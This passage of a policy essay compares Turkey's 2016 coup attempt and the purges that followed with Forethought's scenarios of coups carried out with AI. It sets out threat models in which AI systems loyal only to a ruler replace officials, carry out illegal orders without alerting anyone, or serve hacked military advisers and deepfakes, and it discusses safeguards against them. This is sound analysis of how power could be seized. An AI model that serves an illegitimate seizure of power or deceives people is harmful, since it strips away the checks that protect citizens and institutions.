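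Earlier Turkish governments had not had this kind of help. Hamid notes that when the military forced out an Islamist-led coalition in 1997, the coalition's supporters did not take to the streets in large numbers.

### Crowds against machines

Crowds were effective partly because some soldiers refused to fire on them, and machines might not refuse. But the soldiers on the Bosphorus Bridge did fire, killed dozens of people and still surrendered by morning. Even soldiers who have shot at civilians can give up when they learn that the rest of the army has not joined them. A machine under the plotters' control would keep its position until someone destroyed it, disabled it or ordered it to stop. Automation could therefore weaken protest even where human soldiers would have been willing to shoot.

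A truck parked across a gate blocks a robot tank as effectively as a crewed one, though it doesn't block a drone. But trucks may also become automated, and the outcome would then depend on who controlled them. In 2016, thousands of drivers and local officials helped block Istanbul's roads. With self-driving trucks, one order might have put the same barricades in place sooner, but a plotter who had taken over the control system could have kept every truck in its depot.

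Street protest also informs people who are still deciding which side to take. Even if machines can clear a square, they may have to do it in public, and Singh regards violence during a coup as a sign that the plotters are weak. Human officers who saw the killing might turn against the plotters, but this protection against coups shrinks as machines replace officers.

### Making a coup look certain to succeed

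Forethought argues that plotters could hack an army's shared AI adviser, and could also break into military communications to make the coup's success look inevitable. The Turkish plotters tried a simpler version of this with their orders from the General Staff and calls to the opposition. People could check those messages against what Yıldırım and Erdoğan were saying on television. An attacker using AI would have to corrupt or silence those other sources too.

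Video calls may also become less convincing. Plotters could broadcast a fake video of the president resigning, and once people know such fakes exist, they may doubt a real president calling for help. Erdoğan's arrival in Istanbul, where supporters could see him in person, would have been harder to fake, but it came three hours after the call.

Defenders can use AI too. Forethought recommends having several suppliers for military AI, sharing advanced systems among many institutions, and using AI to secure critical networks before attackers can exploit them. An officer whose AI adviser reported that the coup had succeeded could then check with another company's system. This works only if the second system has its own sources of information, since two systems that read the same hacked messages would give the same wrong answer. Defenders would also have to act quickly, because a false report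 that goes uncorrected until morning may be enough for a coup to succeed. In 2016 the government took about an hour to make its first public statement.

CNN Türk shows the value of an independent channel. The AKP had spent years bringing the press under its influence, but when it most needed an audience that night, it benefited from a broadcaster it did not fully control. Viewers who distrusted the government had more reason to believe a station the government had often attacked.

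Plotters might also use AI to change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group, discussing the statement with a model shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average, and the most persuasive combination of methods shifted it by an estimated 15.9. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

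Those are large effects for a short conversation, and newer models may be more persuasive. But the volunteers had time to read, heard no competing messages, and risked nothing by changing their minds. On the night of a coup, people have to decide whether to risk being shot, often while hearing contradictory reports. Their beliefs about who is winning may matter more than their opinion of the government, and the experiments did not measure those beliefs. The results are more relevant to an executive coup, in which a leader has months or years to win people over. Forethought describes a head of state who uses superior AI to win landslide elections.

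### Strikes and legitimacy

Forethought also argues that a new ruler could defeat strikes by replacing the strikers with AI. The Turkish case cannot test this, because the coup collapsed before anyone could organise a strike. In a future coup, a ruler could ignore a walkout from the first day if offices, ports and power stations already ran on automated systems. Otherwise, the ruler might face weeks of disruption while buying and installing the machines, and the people who could install them might be on strike too.

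Force alone does not make people accept a ruler as legitimate. The academics who introduce KONDA's report argue that even coups, which use illegal methods, fail without social support. The Turkish plotters evidently cared about approval, since they appealed to the rule of law in their statement and promised to honour Turkey's international agreements. But disapproval restrains a ruler mainly when people can act on it, so a government served by machines could survive with much less public support. It would still need other countries to trade with it, unless it could produce everything it needed.

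## The purges, and how AI could replace officials

On 16 July, while soldiers were still surrendering, the authorities moved against 2,745 judges. Four days later the cabinet declared a state of emergency, which the government extended seven times and which lasted two years. *How the 2016 coup attempt changed Turkey for good* (Ünveren and Solaker, 2026) counts 32 emergency decrees in that period. Many came with long lists of names, and everyone listed lost their job. The government also closed 2,761 institutions, including schools, charities and media outlets.

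In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that abolished the office of prime minister and greatly expanded the president's powers. The AKP had too few seats to call the referendum alone, so it relied on the nationalist MHP. The political scientist Ersin Kalaycıoğlu told Ünveren and Solaker that the new system was a change of regime, and that habits of emergency rule had continued after the emergency ended. Whether the change was an executive coup is debatable, because parliament and the voters approved it, but it had much the same result as one.

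The official defence is that the state had no gentler way to protect itself. In *July 15, Ten Years Later*, an essay for the pro-government think tank SETA, Beriş (2026) argues that the Gülen movement had been placing cadets in the military academies since the 1980s and organising them in cells whose members knew little about the wider network. He credits the decrees with cutting off the movement's supply of recruits.

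### Dismissals, detentions and convictions

The government's review commission counted 125,678 dismissals from public service, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Report on state of emergency moves released* (2019). According to official figures cited by Ünveren and Solaker, police detained or arrested about 390,000 people over suspected Gülen ties between 2016 and 2025, and about 113,000 went into pretrial detention.

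By the tenth anniversary, the Justice Ministry had counted 720,580 people in legal proceedings, 83,836 of them in cases that were still open, according to Haberler's *FETÖ/PDY soruşturmalarında 720 bin 580 kişiye adli işlem yapıldı* (2026). A few days earlier, Justice Minister Akın Gürlek had told the pro-government newspaper Sabah that there had been 127,102 convictions and that 10,485 people were in prison, according to the Gülen-linked Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey has investigated more than 720,000, convicted 127,000 over alleged Gülen links* (2026). *Hizmet Hareketi gönüllülerine yönelik nefret operasyonlarında 720 bin kişi hakkında adli işlem* (2026), from Samanyolu Haber, another Gülen-linked outlet, gives the minister's figure for acquittals as 124,743. About a fifth of the closed cases therefore ended in a conviction and about a fifth in an acquittal. The other 385,000 or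 so apparently ended without either.

Courts convicted 4,891 people over the coup itself and acquitted 2,870, according to ministry figures in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey has investigated more than 700K people over Gülen links*. The government dismissed about 26 times as many people as the courts convicted, according to official figures. The ministry counts 3,000 life sentences, whereas Ünveren and Solaker give 4,130.

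Amnesty International (2018) put the number of dismissals slightly higher, at almost 130,000, but it mainly criticised the evidence behind them. The authorities had treated a deposit in a certain bank, membership of certain unions or use of a particular phone app as proof of terrorist links. Amnesty called the commission reviewing the dismissals a "de facto rubber stamp". By August 2019 the commission had accepted 6,700 appeals and rejected 77,600, a success rate of 8 per cent.

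The European Court of Human Rights has also objected to the convictions. Turkish courts had held that anyone who used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, could in principle be convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation on that basis alone. The European court rejected this approach in a leading case and again for 239 more applicants, according to its *Judgment concerning Türkiye*. In May 2026 it ruled by 11 votes to six that Turkey had breached the ban on punishment without law by convicting Şaban Yasak. That reversed a 2024 ruling, according to ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), a statement by European defence lawyers who say they helped shape the judgment. Two months later, police detained 968 more suspects in raids across all 81 provinces, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye detains nearly 1000 in nationwide raids for 2016 coup links* (2026).

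### The cost of removing people

A ruler who doubts his officials can dismiss them, but he loses their skills, and their replacements may also refuse his orders. He can't observe loyalty directly, so he must rely on signs such as an app on a phone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 officials are disloyal, and a test flags 18 of them along with a tenth of the 980 loyal ones. If the ruler dismisses everyone flagged, he removes 116 people, 98 of them loyal, and keeps two disloyal officials.

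Something similar happened in the air force. About two dozen F-16 pilots took part in the coup, but the purge removed more than 300, according to the Atlantic Council's *Turkey’s fighter pilot problems*. The number of pilots per aircraft fell from over 1.25 to 0.8. Estimates for all combat pilots are higher. Proto Thema's *Turkish pilots recalled to plug gaps in depleted air force* (2017) cites Western military officials who put the loss at about 600, or half the total. *TRAINING*, an article in the trade magazine Arabian Aerospace, repeats media reports of up to 716 pilots lost and a ratio below 0.4.

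In August 2016 the defence minister denied that the air force was short of pilots, according to Azernews' *No shortage of pilots in Turkish Air Force* (2016). A month later the air force publicly asked experienced pilots to return. Al-Monitor (2017) reported that in 2017 the government issued an emergency decree to force former pilots to leave private-sector jobs and rejoin the air force. Only 40 of the 300 pilots it called up responded, according to Arabian Aerospace.

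The pilot shortage does not seem to have threatened Erdoğan's hold on power. Dawn's *Depleted by coup, Turkish air force seeks to lure back seasoned pilots* quotes a NATO diplomat who had seen no change yet in Turkey's commitments to the alliance's operations. Erdoğan might also have preferred a weaker air force that he trusted, since Turkish jets had bombed Ankara during the coup attempt.

The effect on the courts is harder to measure. The European Commission's *Türkiye report 2025* (2025) attributes their inefficiency partly to frequent transfers of judges and prosecutors and to inexperienced appointees in the high criminal courts. It doesn't trace either problem to the 2016 purges, and nine years is long enough for a new judge to learn the job.

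### What AI could do for a ruler

AI might let a ruler purge fewer loyal officials even before it replaced anyone. If better surveillance cut the share of loyal officials wrongly flagged from a tenth to a hundredth, the ruler in the example would dismiss about 28 people instead of 116. But a system trained on Turkish case files would learn from the same weak signs. In the "payphone investigations" that the Gülen-linked Turkish Minute describes, prosecutors find a suspected member's number in a payphone's call records, then assume that the numbers dialled just before and after it also belong to members, without knowing what anyone said. A computer that applied this rule to every payphone in the country would quickly produce false accusations.

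Forethought argues that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would change this. Turkey already has many unused leads. Samanyolu Haber reports that by the end of June 2026 officials had examined 1,999,434 files of tip-offs about alleged Gülenists and opened no investigation in 1,561,489 of them. Many probably contained nothing worth investigating. But with enough AI investigators, a government could look for an offence in the life of everyone named, prosecute its opponents and ignore the same offence among its friends.

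The next step would be to replace officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put his directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts let him continue. Forethought worries most about replacing officials in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

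Human officials can refuse an order, leak it or resign over it. Forethought's example is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public could see from the resignations that something was wrong, and Nixon was out of office within a year. An obedient machine would have carried out the order without alerting anyone.

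Finally, a ruler could replace his own allies. Forethought argues that a coup leader who began with human supporters could later discard all of them, including the closest, and act entirely as he wished. In Turkey, Erdoğan needed the MHP because it had votes in parliament. AI could not have cast those votes, so the party would have kept its influence for as long as parliament mattered. Allies whose work AI could do are in a weaker position. They have good reason to object before AI can replace them, but they face the same coordination problem as officers on the night of a coup, because anyone who objects alone risks being removed first.

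Ordinary citizens could lose influence too. Forethought compares AI to oil, because a government that can fund itself by taxing AI companies has less financial reason to keep its people prosperous.

### Why this helps a government more than rebels

The plotters of 15 July had one night and controlled no ministry, whereas Erdoğan had years and the legal authority to hire, dismiss and spend. A president who wanted loyal AI in the civil service could buy it openly in the name of efficiency, and each purchase might be lawful. The two years after the coup attempt may therefore be a closer precedent for an AI-enabled coup than the attempt itself.

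In Forethought's scenario of an executive coup, the head of state uses AI to cripple the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Erdoğan also gained emergency powers, but after a real attack, so his case fits the scenario only in part. The aftermath in Turkey is also a poor guide to the other danger Forethought describes, a coup by the head of an AI company, who would start without a state's legal powers.

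A bigger difficulty is that Turkey concentrated power without advanced AI. Plenty of people were willing to help. Prosecutors brought the cases, judges convicted defendants and officials processed the dismissals. Gürlek, the source of the conviction figures, was Istanbul's chief prosecutor before he became justice minister in 2026. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Turkey lashes out at European Parliament report urging EU sanctions*, the European Parliament called him a key actor "in the state's repressive machinery", and Turkey's foreign ministry rejected this as a distortion.

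Selective prosecution did not need AI either. The European Commission reports that the authorities arrested 28 opposition mayors and removed them from office in the year to September 2025. Erdoğan's main rival, Istanbul mayor Ekrem İmamoğlu, has been under arrest since March 2025. No current or former metropolitan mayor from the ruling parties has faced an anti-corruption prosecution.

The need for human cooperation is a weak check when officials agree with the ruler, benefit from obeying him or fear for their jobs. It still restrained Erdoğan in some cases. Judges acquitted nearly as many alleged Gülenists as they convicted. A court threw out a terrorism charge against İmamoğlu, which kept the government from putting a trustee in charge of Istanbul, although the prosecutor appealed. The opposition won the mayoralties of Istanbul and Ankara in 2019 and again in 2024, which would have been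 impossible if every election official had been willing to falsify the count. Officials loyal only to Erdoğan would have removed these limits too.

### Dependence on suppliers and engineers

A ruler who automated the government would still need somebody to supply and maintain the systems. Turkey depended on a foreign supplier in this way for its F-16s. According to Arabian Aerospace, it wanted to recruit Pakistani pilots to fly them, but the United States blocked the plan because the original contract gave Washington a say over access by third countries. A foreign AI company, or its government, could hold a similar veto over a state's automated tax offices and courts.

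If one company supplied all the systems, the ruler would have to trust that company and the engineers who train, test and update its models, instead of more than 100,000 officials. This could be better for him, since a few hundred engineers are easier to watch and to pay well. But a disloyal engineer could do far more damage than a disloyal clerk, and the ruler would probably need other engineers to tell him whether he really controlled the system.

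Running the models on government computers would stop a supplier from switching them off overnight, but the government would still need people who understand them. Forethought expects AI to eventually take over AI development too. The ruler would then depend on whoever controlled the systems doing that work.

### Safeguards for government AI

Forethought proposes that governments use advanced AI only for legitimate state functions, never to advance a party or entrench the people in office, and that several bodies oversee this use. It also wants the legislature and oversight bodies to have AI that is good at strategy and analysis, so that a president's advisers are not far better than everyone else's. Developers should log how people use their systems and review the records over time, because a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to an attempt to seize power.

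Courts would also need access to the system's records and an independent AI tool to examine them, because a judge reviewing 10,000 automated dismissals can't read them all.

Some of these rules would have done little in Turkey in 2016. The emergency decrees had the force of law, so an AI system that followed the law might have processed every dismissal. To refuse, it would have had to put the constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights above a direct instruction from the government. Oversight by several bodies is also a weak check if one person chooses their members. Turkey's president now appoints the leadership of most key institutions and regulators, according to the European Commission, and members of parliament cannot send him written questions.

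Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while seizing power. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because many leaders would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity, and partly because other powerful people have an interest in defending rules that protect them all. The Turkish emergency counts against both reasons. The failed coup gave Erdoğan an opportunity that no rule about AI would have prevented, and the MHP, which could have defended parliament's powers, helped to reduce them.

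Forethought warns that heads of state might use emergency powers to rush AI into government with minimal oversight. A legislature could pass a law in advance requiring any AI system introduced during an emergency to be shut down after a few weeks unless members vote to keep it. But Turkey's parliament approved the state of emergency and kept renewing it, so such a law would work only if enough members were willing to vote no.
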